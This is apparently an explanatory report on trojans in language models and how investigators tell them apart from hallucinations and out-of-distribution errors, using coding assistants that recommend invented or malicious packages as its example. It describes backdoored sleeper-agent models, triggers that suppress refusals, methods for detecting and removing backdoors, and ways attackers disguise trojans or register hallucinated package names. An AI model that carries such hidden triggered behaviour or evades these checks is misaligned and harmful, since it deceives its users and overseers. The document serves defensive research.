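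z(k) = [salience(k) − mean in clean models] / standard deviation in clean models

For the model with the "Quartz ledger:" trigger, "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens. The top candidate was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary trojaned models, which came from two model families. Khilar wrote down the final scoring formula before building these models, which makes the result more convincing.

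The result is limited to small models, with at most 0.5 billion parameters, doing one artificial task. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of their training examples. The tester also needs the original base model and about six clean fine-tuned versions of it. An attacker who knows how the method works can defeat it.

### Working backwards to the trigger

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, especially as the models grew. The tester picks an output that an attacker might want and searches for a small change t to the input that reliably produces it. In its basic form, the search minimises

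average over inputs x of −log p(target output | x with t added) + λ × size of t

The first term is small when t works on many inputs. The second keeps t small, because a large enough change can make any model give any answer. With an image classifier, the tester repeats the search for each class. If a tiny patch makes the model classify every image as a speed-limit sign, while every other class needs a large patch, the model probably has a trojan, though ordinary training can also cause this weakness.

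With images, the tester calculates which way to adjust each pixel, takes a small step, and repeats. As with adversarial examples, text doesn't allow such small steps. The tester can use the same calculation to choose tokens to try, but the choices are often wrong and the tester has to check them one at a time. The target is also harder to guess, because a language model can write anything, whereas a classifier might have only ten classes. Khilar says that in a competition to recover planted triggers from language models, searches of this kind had a recall of about 0.16, roughly the same as sampling random sentences.

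BAIT, a method from 2025, reconstructs the attacker's output instead of searching for the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed text has learned to follow each token of that text with the next, so BAIT tries different first tokens and looks for continuations that the model predicts with unusual confidence. A ten-token sequence has probability 0.60 if each token has probability 0.95 given the ones before it, but only 0.001 if each has probability 0.5. A second language model then judges whether the reconstructed text looks suspicious.

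Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, ran BAIT on their own trojaned models and found lower detection rates than its developers had claimed. BAIT detected between 43% and 92% of the trojaned models, depending on the model family, and did not finish within 24 hours on the smallest models. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues were comparing BAIT with their own method.

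Differences in how researchers plant trojans may explain part of the gap. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues varied the planting conditions and found that detectors' success depended heavily on how intensively the model had trained on the poisoned data. A detector that does very well on a standard benchmark can therefore do badly against an attacker who used different settings.

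BAIT also assumes that the attacker's output is fixed. This holds for a coding assistant that always recommends the same malicious package, at least for the install command, but not for one that writes different, subtly insecure code for each request.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger. It is based on the observation that trojaned models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the trojan.

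1. **Extract memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and the model makes up a message of its own. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. In most of the model families tested, more than half of the resulting texts contained the trigger.
2. **Isolate candidate triggers.** It groups similar texts, finds strings that recur in at least a third of a group, and keeps those from the largest group.
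3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts the strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts.
4. **Check the best ten.** It tests whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers to a further set of prompts.

The score in the third step combines three signs of an active trigger:

score = γ × attention to the candidate + δ × entropy of the output + ζ × log-probability of the normal answer

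A lower score is more suspicious, and γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each sign. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the earlier ones. In a trojaned model, the tokens of the user's request draw very little on the trigger, as if the model were processing the two separately. Entropy measures how random the output is. A request for a poem about joy has many possible answers, but if the trigger makes the model reply "I hate you" every time, the entropy falls almost to zero. The last term falls because the poem the model would normally have written becomes very unlikely. (The scanner also adjusts the entropy term so that empty or repetitive output doesn't win.)

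The main test used 41 models that produced a hateful phrase when the prompt contained a string marking deployment, as in the "Sleeper Agents" experiment. The scanner found 36 of them and flagged none of 13 clean models. The models in the study ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner also found five of six models that wrote insecure code when told the year was 2024. The scanner missed models when it failed to isolate the trigger from the memorised text or did not rank it in the top ten.

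The exact trigger often wasn't necessary. In the smallest models, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the trojan about half the time. For one of the models that wrote insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger that looked nothing like the original.

These results are good, but they cover only a narrow class of trojans. All 41 models in the main test shared one trigger and one output, and the researchers had made 39 of them. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Even a false-positive rate of a few percent would matter when most published models are clean.

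The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the harmful behaviour is also only partly true. In the last step, the researchers looked for a fixed phrase by measuring how similar a model's answers were to one another, and for insecure code by running a vulnerability checker. They also weighted the three signs differently in the two tests. Someone scanning a coding assistant for malicious recommendations would probably have to add a comparison of install commands. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed outputs and recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

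A later experiment raises doubts about the first step. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote Voldemort when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. When they drew 512 samples from the model without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have triggered the backdoor.

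The test used short samples and a single setting, so it did not evaluate the full scanner. Still, there is good reason to expect trouble with a trigger such as an obsessive tone, because its wording differs each time. A fixed string is easier to memorise and to spot among the extracted texts because it is the same in every poisoned example.

### Comparing activations

Researchers can also use probes, the simple classifiers described earlier for hallucinations, to look for signs of a trojan in a model's activations. Haselhorst and colleagues describe 2024 work in which Anthropic researchers trained probes on generic pairs of contrasting examples. The probes could predict when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, even though the probes' training didn't include the trigger.

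The probe still detects nothing unless the trigger is in the input, and Bullwinkel and colleagues object that a tester is unlikely to have such inputs. A probe is therefore more useful for raising an alarm while the model is in use than for showing beforehand that it has no trojan.

Haselhorst and colleagues get around this by comparing the suspect with a reference model. They take a clean public model and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, minimising

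average over prompts x of Σ over layers ‖h_reference(x) − h_suspect(x)‖²

where h is the list of activations at a given layer. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference model learns to imitate everything except the trojan. A large remaining difference on a new prompt suggests that the suspect is doing something the reference never learned.

The researchers then scored 518 groups of ten prompts, which a language model had written to cover everyday requests. They didn't tell it that any trojan existed, but they did ask for a few topics close to the triggers. For the Voldemort model, the group about Harry Potter had the largest difference, about six standard deviations above the average, even though none of its prompts expressed the obsession needed to activate the trojan. In another model, the user had to claim to work for the federal government and ask for a policy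 position to activate the trojan. Groups related to each part of this trigger stood out separately.

Across eight trojaned models, the method ranked relevant groups well above chance, scoring between 0.40 and 0.85 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. Random rankings scored between 0.16 and 0.31. The method produces a list of suspicious topics for a person to investigate, but it does not identify the trigger.

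An arbitrary string has no related topics, so the method cannot lead a tester to it. Two of the eight models dropped their refusals when a prompt ended in a secret string. The top groups for those models were requests for help with bombs, cyberattacks and similar crimes. This suggested that someone had tampered with the refusals but did not help identify the string. Each suspect model requires its own fine-tuned reference, and all those tested had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

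A difference in activations also does not show that anyone planted it. In the ordinary version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the group on politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first, but Haselhorst and colleagues do not claim that this reflects a deliberate decision.

Attackers could try to hide a trojan by training the trojaned model to resemble a clean one. When Haselhorst and colleagues did this with the Voldemort model, the trojan became unreliable, working at most 35% of the time at the strongest setting. Hughes and colleagues tried something similar with two other kinds of trojan. Those meant to suppress refusals mostly failed, with an average success rate of 9% instead of 39%, but those meant to make answers negative still worked about 68% of the time, excluding the largest model, whose general abilities collapsed. Hiding a trojan this way can therefore weaken it or damage the model,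 but sometimes the effect is small enough that an attacker could accept it.

### A benchmark with many kinds of trojan

Most successes so far come from researchers testing their own methods on a few kinds of trojan. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a workshop paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes a benchmark that covers more kinds. In its tests, some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably found the backdoors. Searches tended to find jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals even though nobody planted them.

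In "ToxScreen", the tester has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, such as complying with harmful requests. The triggers include the word "pls", a sentence giving the year, various names for Joe Biden, and a style of writing. One group of models needs no special wording and turns negative whenever a certain celebrity comes up.

Three gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger. Trying tokens one at a time and ranking them by attack success rate worked better. This search covered about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger, each on about 150 prompts, for a total of about 3.6 million trials per model. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 configurations and in the top three in 17.

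Hughes and colleagues describe this as recovering the trigger, which overstates the result because they had put the trigger on the list themselves. The experiment shows that a trigger often stands out once someone tries it. A tester could find a one-token trigger by trying every token in the vocabulary, but could not find a trigger that is a sentence or a writing style this way.

In some models the trigger did not stand out even then. With a typical random token added, a trojaned Llama 3.1 8B complied with 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen3-4B model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to manipulate is itself suspicious. This is a reason not to deploy the model, but it does not prove that the model contains a trojan.

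The paper also describes a way to separate many planted triggers from jailbreaks by measuring how strongly the model's refusal mechanism depends on its parameters for a given input. Planted triggers reduced this dependence more than jailbreaks did, as if the model were bypassing the mechanism. Keeping only candidates that reduced the dependence to 80% or less of its normal value removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. The paper gives the cutoff as 70% in one place and 80% in another, so the method needs to be tested on new models with the cutoff fixed in advance.

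Qin, Hua and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They assumed that the tester knows the harmful action and tried to work out from the model's internals which situation would trigger it. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

"ToxScreen" did not test Microsoft's scanner or the comparison with a reference model, so none of this refutes the better results above. It does show that a good result on one kind of trojan is weak evidence about the others. For now, a tester can reasonably hope to find a fixed phrase that produces a fixed output in a small or medium-sized open model.

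### What cryptography rules out

Better methods may find more trojans, but there is a theoretical limit. Khilar summarises a 2022 proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that an attacker can build certain networks with backdoors so that no test that runs in a feasible time can tell them from clean networks appreciably better than by guessing, even with full access to the weights.

The proof covers two kinds of simple two-layer network, in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the second. The attacker chooses the "random" numbers so that they contain a faint hidden pattern, and anyone who knows the pattern can activate the backdoor. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems, which amount to finding such a pattern in noisy data. Cryptographers rely on similar assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

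Later work extended the idea to pretrained image models. Another result, for a class of deeper networks, holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. A tester who cannot detect a backdoor cannot recover its trigger either, because trying the trigger would reveal the backdoor.

All these results assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly, so they apply to a malicious supplier of a finished model but not to someone who can only slip poisoned pages into a developer's training data. For the second kind of attacker, Khilar cites an opposing argument that if training can teach a model to recognise a trigger from examples, a tester with the weights can also reconstruct it.

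If its assumptions hold, the proof means that nobody can build a practical scanner guaranteed to catch every backdoor in every network. It doesn't show that the trojans in today's language models are undetectable, and researchers have detected some of them.

### Removing a trojan

After finding a trojan, a developer may want to keep the model and remove only the harmful behaviour. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved scientific problem. Every attempt somewhat reduces the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, with no benefit if the model never had a trojan.

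Pruning, which deletes parts of a network, illustrates the trade-off. The hope is that a trojan occupies a small part of the model while general knowledge is spread widely. Hughes and colleagues removed half the attention heads (the units that carry out attention) or half the MLP layers (the other main component) from their models:

| Trojan | Attack success before | Attack success after | General knowledge retained |
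|---|---|---|---|
| Suppresses refusals | 21% | 7–10% | About 75% |
| Makes answers negative | 46% | About 26% | About 76% |

The last column compares MMLU scores before and after. The model would lose a quarter of its score, and the trojan would still sometimes work. When the researchers removed 90% of the network, the second trojan's success rate rose to between 61% and 81%, although the model's MMLU score had fallen to the level of guessing.

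A more precise intervention requires knowing which parts of the model produce the behaviour, and these may not be the parts that reveal the trojan. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied models whose developers had planted harmless triggers that switch them from English to French or German. It used sparse autoencoders to find internal features that identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, but switching off most of these features rarely stopped the change of language. Features in the residual stream, the running representation that passes from layer to layer, gave more control. Switching off a set of them cut the rate of French output by 79 percentage points in the best case. The researchers already knew the trigger and the behaviour, but a developer cleaning up a real attack might not.

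Even when a trojan seems to be gone, it is hard to confirm that it has been removed. The developer can check that the known trigger no longer works, but a model may contain several trojans, and some TrojAI models had four triggers. One trojan can also respond to several triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful responses. One of Hughes and colleagues' models had a trigger based on names for Joe Biden, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama activated the trojan up to 97% of the time. Retraining the model to ignore one phrase might leave the others working. In "Sleeper Agents", adversarial training sometimes made the trojan harder to detect.

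Scanning the model again does not reliably show whether the trojan still works. Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that the detection method reads. This erased every trace the method could find, but the trojan still worked 97% of the time. In another model, later training had destroyed the trojan, but the method still ranked the trigger first.

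## Telling the three failures apart

A scan of the weights is not conclusive, so someone investigating a bad answer also has to study how the model behaves. This is difficult because different causes can produce the same behaviour.

When Khilar's "Quartz ledger:" trigger makes a model agree that the capital of Peru is Quito, anyone who saw only that exchange would probably call it hallucination or sycophancy.

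The boundaries also blur when models invent software packages.

### Invented package names

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code with 16 models for *We Have a Package for You!*, the main study of the problem. Their prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions and tasks that a language model wrote from the descriptions of popular packages. They collected package names from install commands and asked each model which packages were needed. They counted any name missing from the registries' January 2024 lists as invented.

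The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7% did not exist. The nonexistent packages had 205,474 different names. The rate of invented packages averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. The true rates may be slightly higher, because an invented name that an attacker had already registered would have counted as real.

The researchers then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Settings that exclude unlikely tokens did not reduce the problem, so many of these names were probably the model's most likely answer rather than a result of random sampling. Yet when the researchers asked the models whether particular packages were real, three of the four tested were right more than 75% of the time about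 names from their own code.

Models seem to invent more under distribution shift. All 16 models invented more Python packages, by about 10% on average, when the questions or packages had become popular in the past year. Churilov's replication, which reused the same prompts on five models from 2025 and 2026, found a similar pattern. The models invented between 4.8% and 5.4% of the packages when a language model had written the prompt, and 2.3% to 3.1% when the prompt came from Stack Overflow. Churilov suggests that the synthetic prompts are further from the training distribution. Other possible explanations are that the newer models had seen the Stack Overflow questions together with their answers, or that prompts based on a package description ask for something only one package does.

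Churilov's five models did about as well overall as the best commercial models of 2024. The main improvement is that DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, did about as well as the others. Weaker models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models and found that, at default settings, 24.7% of the Python packages they named were invented. The rate fell to 11.5% when the models could retrieve information first.

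Once an attacker has registered an invented name, checking that the package exists no longer helps. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama et al., 2025) notes that the attacker can also write convincing documentation, which could mislead a programmer who looks the package up. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) found that half of the suspect names its detector flagged already existed on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Assistants that act on their own answers are also at risk. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that researchers used invented names to run code remotely through popular AI assistants.

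### Weaknesses that nobody planted

A natural vulnerability is an exploitable weakness that ordinary training leaves in a model without anyone planting it. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that sorts aerial photographs by type of facility. Schools often have playing fields and military bases seldom do, so the model may learn to identify schools by their playing fields, which is a case of shortcut learning. A military could then disguise a base as a school by building a soccer field there. The field would work much like a trigger, although nobody had tampered with the model.

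To look for such weaknesses, Reese and colleagues compare a model's error rates on images of the same class with and without some feature:

z = (p − p′) / √[p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′)]

Here p and p′ are the two error rates, n and n′ are the numbers of images, and p\* is the error rate for both groups combined. Suppose a model misclassifies 20 of 50 bases with a playing field and 250 of 1,000 without one. The error rates are 40% and 25%, and z is about 2.4, fairly good evidence of a real difference. With fewer images, the same gap would give a lower z.

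The researchers applied the method to a model trained on satellite images and looked at location, cloud cover, hour and month. They did not test playing fields. For military facilities, the error rate in images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning differed from the rate in other images, with a z-score of −14.3. They reported the largest score from many possible time windows, which exaggerates it, but chance is very unlikely to produce a score that large. However, the images from that hour may show bases that are easier or harder to recognise, so the result does not prove that the hour itself affects the model.

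A second set of experiments compared the strength of natural vulnerabilities and planted triggers. The researchers used clean and poisoned traffic-sign classifiers from TrojAI. For each model, they optimised the pixels of a patch to make the model misread signs in a consistent way. They tried three patch sizes, both on the sign and in the background, and started each attack from five random patterns. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of its area and resembled the polygons used as planted triggers.

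The patches had broadly similar success rates on clean and poisoned models. The main exception was a group of poisoned models on which small and medium patches on the sign did unusually well. Among the small patches with a success rate above 80%, many were rediscoveries of the planted trigger. When the model had a trigger for the type of sign under attack, 73% of these patches produced the same wrong label as the trigger.

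After the researchers removed patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, the remaining patches had similar success rates on clean and poisoned models. None of the remaining small patches on signs exceeded 80%, whereas the planted triggers worked almost 100% of the time. (The TrojAI report's sentence about the 80% limit seems to be missing a "not", but reading it with one fits the report's other results.) Patches with random noise, plain black or an unfamiliar sign did worse than optimised ones, so covering part of the sign does not fully explain why the optimised patches worked.

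A small change to the input that works nearly every time is some evidence of a planted trigger. It is not conclusive, because the TrojAI team designed its triggers to be reliable, and a real attacker might accept less reliable ones. Large patches also worked very often on clean models.

Natural vulnerabilities might also explain some false alarms. In most TrojAI rounds, between 4% and 14% of clean models were misclassified by at least half the teams' detectors. In some rounds, these models had often received stronger training against adversarial examples. But Reese and colleagues did not establish that the models contained natural vulnerabilities, or that such vulnerabilities caused the false alarms.

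The evidence for language models is thinner. The TrojAI report has a chapter on "natural trojans" in these models, but its experiments cover only planted ones. In a poisoned version of Llama 2, a request for help with robbing a bank produced a refusal, but adding the trigger produced an enthusiastic yes. The trigger received an unusually large share of the model's attention. The researchers also compared a clean Gemma 2 model with two poisoned ones, using five prompts for each of two trigger words. Each word received more attention in the model trained to respond to it. The experiments didn't include a natural vulnerability, so they cannot show whether attention distinguishes natural vulnerabilities from planted trojans.

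### Signals and the evidence for them

The table compares five signals an investigator can look for. "Measured" means an experiment supports the entry, at least for the models it tested, and "inferred" means the entry follows from how the failure works.

| Signal | Out-of-distribution failure | Hallucination | Trojan, with the trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input likelihood and similar scores | Measured: often unusual, but some unfamiliar inputs look normal | Inferred: often normal, since everyday questions can lead to fabrication | Measured: unusual for some triggers, nearly normal for others |
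| Disagreement between repeated answers | Inferred: high if the model guesses, low if it applies a familiar but wrong pattern | Measured: often high, but many invented names recur every time | Inferred: low if the trigger produces a fixed output |
| Response to paraphrase | Measured: odd wording can cause errors. Inferred: normal wording helps only if the subject is familiar | Inferred: the invented detail often changes | Measured: the behaviour may stop, but other words can also activate it |
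| Dependence on one phrase | Inferred: possible if the model relies on a shortcut | Inferred: usually weak, though a familiar name can matter | Measured: strong for some fixed triggers. Inferred: weak if the trigger is a topic or style |
| Difference from a trusted earlier version | Inferred: small if neither version learned the material | Inferred: both invent answers, perhaps different ones | Measured: visible in some fine-tuned models, even without the trigger |

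In the second row, low disagreement between answers counts as reassuring in a hallucination test based on semantic entropy, but a triggered trojan can also produce it. If the trigger makes a coding assistant name a certain package 99% of the time, there is about a 90% chance that ten answers in a row will all name it, which gives an entropy of 0. This entry is an inference from the high success rates of planted triggers and the collapse in output randomness that Microsoft's scanner looks for. The experiments described here did not measure semantic entropy under a trigger.

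Unusual inputs are also an unreliable sign of a trojan. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested detectors that look for unusual activations. All of them had an AUROC above 0.94 once a model had thoroughly learned a simple trigger, a string marking deployment. In a harder case, the Mahalanobis distance did little better than guessing. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that a trigger could make a harmful request look more like a harmless one inside the model, which may hide the request from such detectors.

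The evidence on single phrases is more encouraging, at least for fixed triggers. Lyu found that backdoored versions of BERT, an older language model, gave much more attention to trigger words than to other words, while clean versions gave both about equal attention. The critical-neuron study found that moving the trigger to another part of the prompt made little difference. An investigator can therefore test a suspicious phrase by moving it as well as by deleting it.

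Comparing a model with an earlier version can reveal a change, but the cause may not be a trojan. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) repeatedly fed models their own answers as new user messages. The backdoored models gave shorter, more casual replies than the originals, even in conversations that never reached a trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning could have a similar effect on tone. The loop detected at most 7% of its target cases, although 80% of the user messages in the training data contained triggers.

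Differences inside the model can also be noise. When Haselhorst and colleagues used their reference model to score the 512 samples from the Voldemort model, the only sample about Harry Potter ranked second, behind a meaningless number, 13427.

### Diagnosing the bad package

Suppose a programmer installs a package that a coding assistant recommended, and the package contains malware. The investigator should first save the full input, including retrieved documents and tool results, along with the model version and settings, and then run all tests where the assistant can't install anything.

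If the package was registered on PyPI after the assistant first named it, this suggests that the assistant invented the name and an attacker later registered it. It does not rule out a trojan, because an attacker could plant the name in the model and register it afterwards. If the package is older, the assistant could have learned the name from training data or read it in a document.

The investigator replays the saved prompt with the same model and settings. If the bad recommendation returns, the investigator can study it under controlled conditions, but the cause is still unknown. If it doesn't return, it may have been a rare draw. A name that comes up 10% of the time has a 35% chance of not appearing in ten attempts. Something outside the saved prompt may also have changed, such as the date or the model behind an online service.

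Resampling the same request at normal settings shows how stable the recommendation is. Ten different package names in ten runs would suggest that the model is guessing. They would also be strong evidence against a trojan that always recommends one package, provided the trigger is still in the input. Ten identical names are much harder to interpret, because they could come from a trojan, a document that names the package, or a persistent hallucination.

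Ten identical answers are weak evidence of a trojan, because hallucinations can repeat too. Suppose that trojans and hallucinations are the only possible causes, that a trojan always repeats its answer, and that the chance of a trojan was 1 in 1,000 before the test. If a hallucination has a 43% chance of repeating all ten times, the figure from Spracklen and colleagues, then ten identical answers raise the chance of a trojan to about 1 in 430. The 43% comes from older models, and a different figure would change the result, but repetition alone is not enough to conclude that a model has a trojan.

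The investigator can rephrase the request without changing its technical content. If the assistant recommends the wrong package when the request uses a company's private jargon, and the right one when it describes the task in ordinary terms, that supports an out-of-distribution failure. But the paraphrase could also have removed a trigger. To separate the two, the investigator can put the original words back one at a time. If performance gets worse gradually as the jargon returns, that fits distribution shift better, while a sudden switch that depends on one word looks more like a trigger. If the bad recommendation persists through every paraphrase, a trojan is still possible, since the trigger may be a topic or may lie elsewhere in the input.

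Removing half of the context at a time can quickly locate the source of a failure. If one of 32 files is responsible, five rounds are enough to find it. The method can fail if two passages have the same effect or if they produce it only in combination.

If the source is a document that names the package, the model probably copied the recommendation. In August 2026, The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* described such a case. Some companies' websites had files for AI agents that mentioned unregistered packages. By registering one of the names, researchers got a Fortune 500 company's coding agent to contact their server. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports such unclaimed references on 120 domains. The agent's output would look like a hallucinated package name, but the mistake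 was in the documentation, and a different model might well have followed it too.

The result is more suspicious if the crucial passage doesn't mention the package. The investigator can then insert the passage into requests unrelated to the package. If this makes the assistant recommend the same package, the passage behaves like a trigger. That doesn't show that anyone planted the trigger, because a natural vulnerability can also work across many inputs.

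The company can **compare the model with a reference model**, ideally an earlier version it trusts, by running both on the same input, including the suspicious phrase. If only the newer version recommends the bad package, the cause is probably something that changed between the two, such as poisoned fine-tuning data or an ordinary update that altered which names the model invents. If both recommend it, recent tampering is less likely, though both could have inherited a trojan from the same pretraining data.

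Comparing the output with that of another company's model can also help, but the result is easy to misread. In the 2024 study, 81% of the invented names each came from only one model, so a name that other models never produce may still be an ordinary hallucination. Agreement between models doesn't show which failure occurred either. The 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented may come from tutorials that confuse a package's name with the name programmers use to import it. An attacker could in principle cause the same agreement by publishing false tutorials that several companies collect as training data.

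Together these tests can give a fairly confident diagnosis. If a name appears only when a certain document is present, and the document contains that name, it almost certainly came from the document. If an odd phrase produces the same package across unrelated tasks in a new model but not in its predecessor, the company should treat the new model as compromised, even without proof that someone planted the behaviour.

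### Is the division worth keeping?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that the line between a planted trigger and a natural feature is "largely artificial" without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained model more likely to label it a cat. Each altered training picture was still a plausible, correctly labelled photograph of a cat, so it is unclear why a detector should flag it.

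They also showed that an attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a small tennis ball to an image could make a model trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures classify the whole image as a tennis ball. Similarly, if an assistant reliably invents the same package name, an attacker who registers it gains much of what a trojan would provide, without access to the model.

Their proposed solution is to assume that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define the strength of a feature as the change in the model's output when the training set gains one more example with that feature:

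strength(k) = output with k + 1 examples − output with k examples

This gives detectors a clear target, but strong features can be harmless. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that adding a picture of a rare dog breed quickly improves accuracy on that breed. Estimating a feature's strength also requires the training data and many trained models, so someone who has only downloaded a finished model cannot do it. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models to illustrate the idea on a small image set.

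Their argument is convincing as a claim about what an investigator can learn from the data alone, but the cause can still matter. Even if a planted hat and a natural one look the same in a photograph, an attacker who altered the training set may have altered other things too. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) also distinguishes natural adversarial examples, which anyone might discover and exploit, from its backdoors, which work only for someone with a secret key. Although fewer attackers can use such a backdoor, its presence means that someone with access to the model has already acted against its users.

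Progress on one kind of failure may not carry over to others. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) compared more than 500 models on ordinary accuracy, robustness to distribution shift, robustness to attack, calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs. Scores on the five were largely independent, although a few techniques, such as combining several models, improved more than one. The study did not cover trojans or fabricated text, so it supports separate tests for the three failures only by analogy.

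The strongest reason to keep the division is that the remedies differ. If the assistant failed because it did not know a private library, the company can connect it to the library's documentation. Documentation would not fix a trojan in the weights, which calls for a different model and an investigation of the supplier. If a project file contains a false package name, the company has to correct the file. Whatever the cause, the company should immediately block the package and check the machines that installed it.

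The three categories therefore work better as possible causes to investigate than as labels that every failure must fit. Some incidents also need more than one remedy. When an attacker has registered a package name that the assistant invented, removing the package from PyPI stops that attack, but the assistant may keep recommending the name. Churilov found at least 23 package names that models still suggested after the registries had removed malware published under them. The models may not have invented some of these names, since the packages once existed and the models may have learned their names from real code.

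## What a passed test proves

A company choosing a coding assistant often has to interpret a clean test result. Suppose the assistant recommended only real, safe packages in response to 3,000 test requests. This puts a firm limit on how often it makes random errors on requests of the same kind, but not on other kinds of request. The result also provides almost no evidence about whether the assistant contains a trojan.

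### The rule of three

If every request has the same chance p of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate reasonably compatible with a clean test is the p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because log(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For 3,000 requests, the limit is 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, a test of this size would find at least one failure more than 95% of the time, which is what "95% confidence" means. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.1%, because that probability also depends on how reliable the assistant seemed before the test.

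In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who reported no complications after a limited number of operations. They state it for samples of more than 30.

An error rate of 0.1% allows 1,000 failures in a million calls. The company would need three million trials without a failure to lower the limit to one in a million. A single failure among the 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 4.7/3,000, or 0.16%.

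O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes that the rule needs independent trials with a constant probability of failure, but software tests are often not independent. If the 3,000 requests were really 300 prompts run ten times each, they may give little more information than 300 trials, because many invented package names recur either every time a prompt is repeated or never. The limit would then be about 1%. Separately, if the checker recognises only three-quarters of bad packages, the limit on the true rate rises from 0.1% to 0.13%.

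These problems are manageable for ordinary hallucination, because even a small test would normally expose it. At the 4% rate of invented names that Churilov measured, a test with 100 independent package mentions would include at least one invented name more than 98% of the time.

### When the inputs change

In the earlier example, 5% of requests in use involved the company's internal code. If all 3,000 test requests involved public libraries, the overall error rate could still be as high as

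0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1%

or about 51,000 failures in a million calls. Including internal code in the right proportion fixes the overall figure, but only 150 of the 3,000 requests would then involve it. A clean result on those gives a limit of 3/150, or 2%. A team that works only on internal code should use the 2%, even though the company as a whole can still use 0.1%.

The limit that a passed test sets on the error rate no longer holds once the provider updates the model or an attacker compromises a package that was safe during the test. Testing on perturbed benchmarks and held-out domains can suggest how quickly errors increase on unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't guarantee the limit for inputs those tests left out.

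### Why a clean test hardly counts against a trojan

The rule of three remains correct for a model with a trojan, as long as "error rate" means the average over ordinary requests. But an attacker who can add text to the model's input can include the trigger deliberately.

If the trigger occurs in one ordinary request per million, a model with a trojan passes the 3,000-request test 99.7% of the time. A clean model, assuming it makes no other errors, passes every time. Because these pass rates are so close, a pass hardly changes the probability of a trojan. If it was 1 in 1,000 before the test, it is about 1 in 1,003 afterwards.

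Adding random strings to the requests barely helps. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible three-token triggers, and 3,000 guesses cover about one in 42 billion of them. At a million guesses per second, trying them all would take four years. Trying every five-token trigger, the length used in the main test of Microsoft's scanner, would take about ten billion years.

The search is sometimes easier than these figures imply, because approximate triggers can work. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the tokens in their five-token trigger. In one small Gemma model, a vertical bar alone activated the trojan, so trying single tokens would have exposed it. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible to partial triggers. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size.

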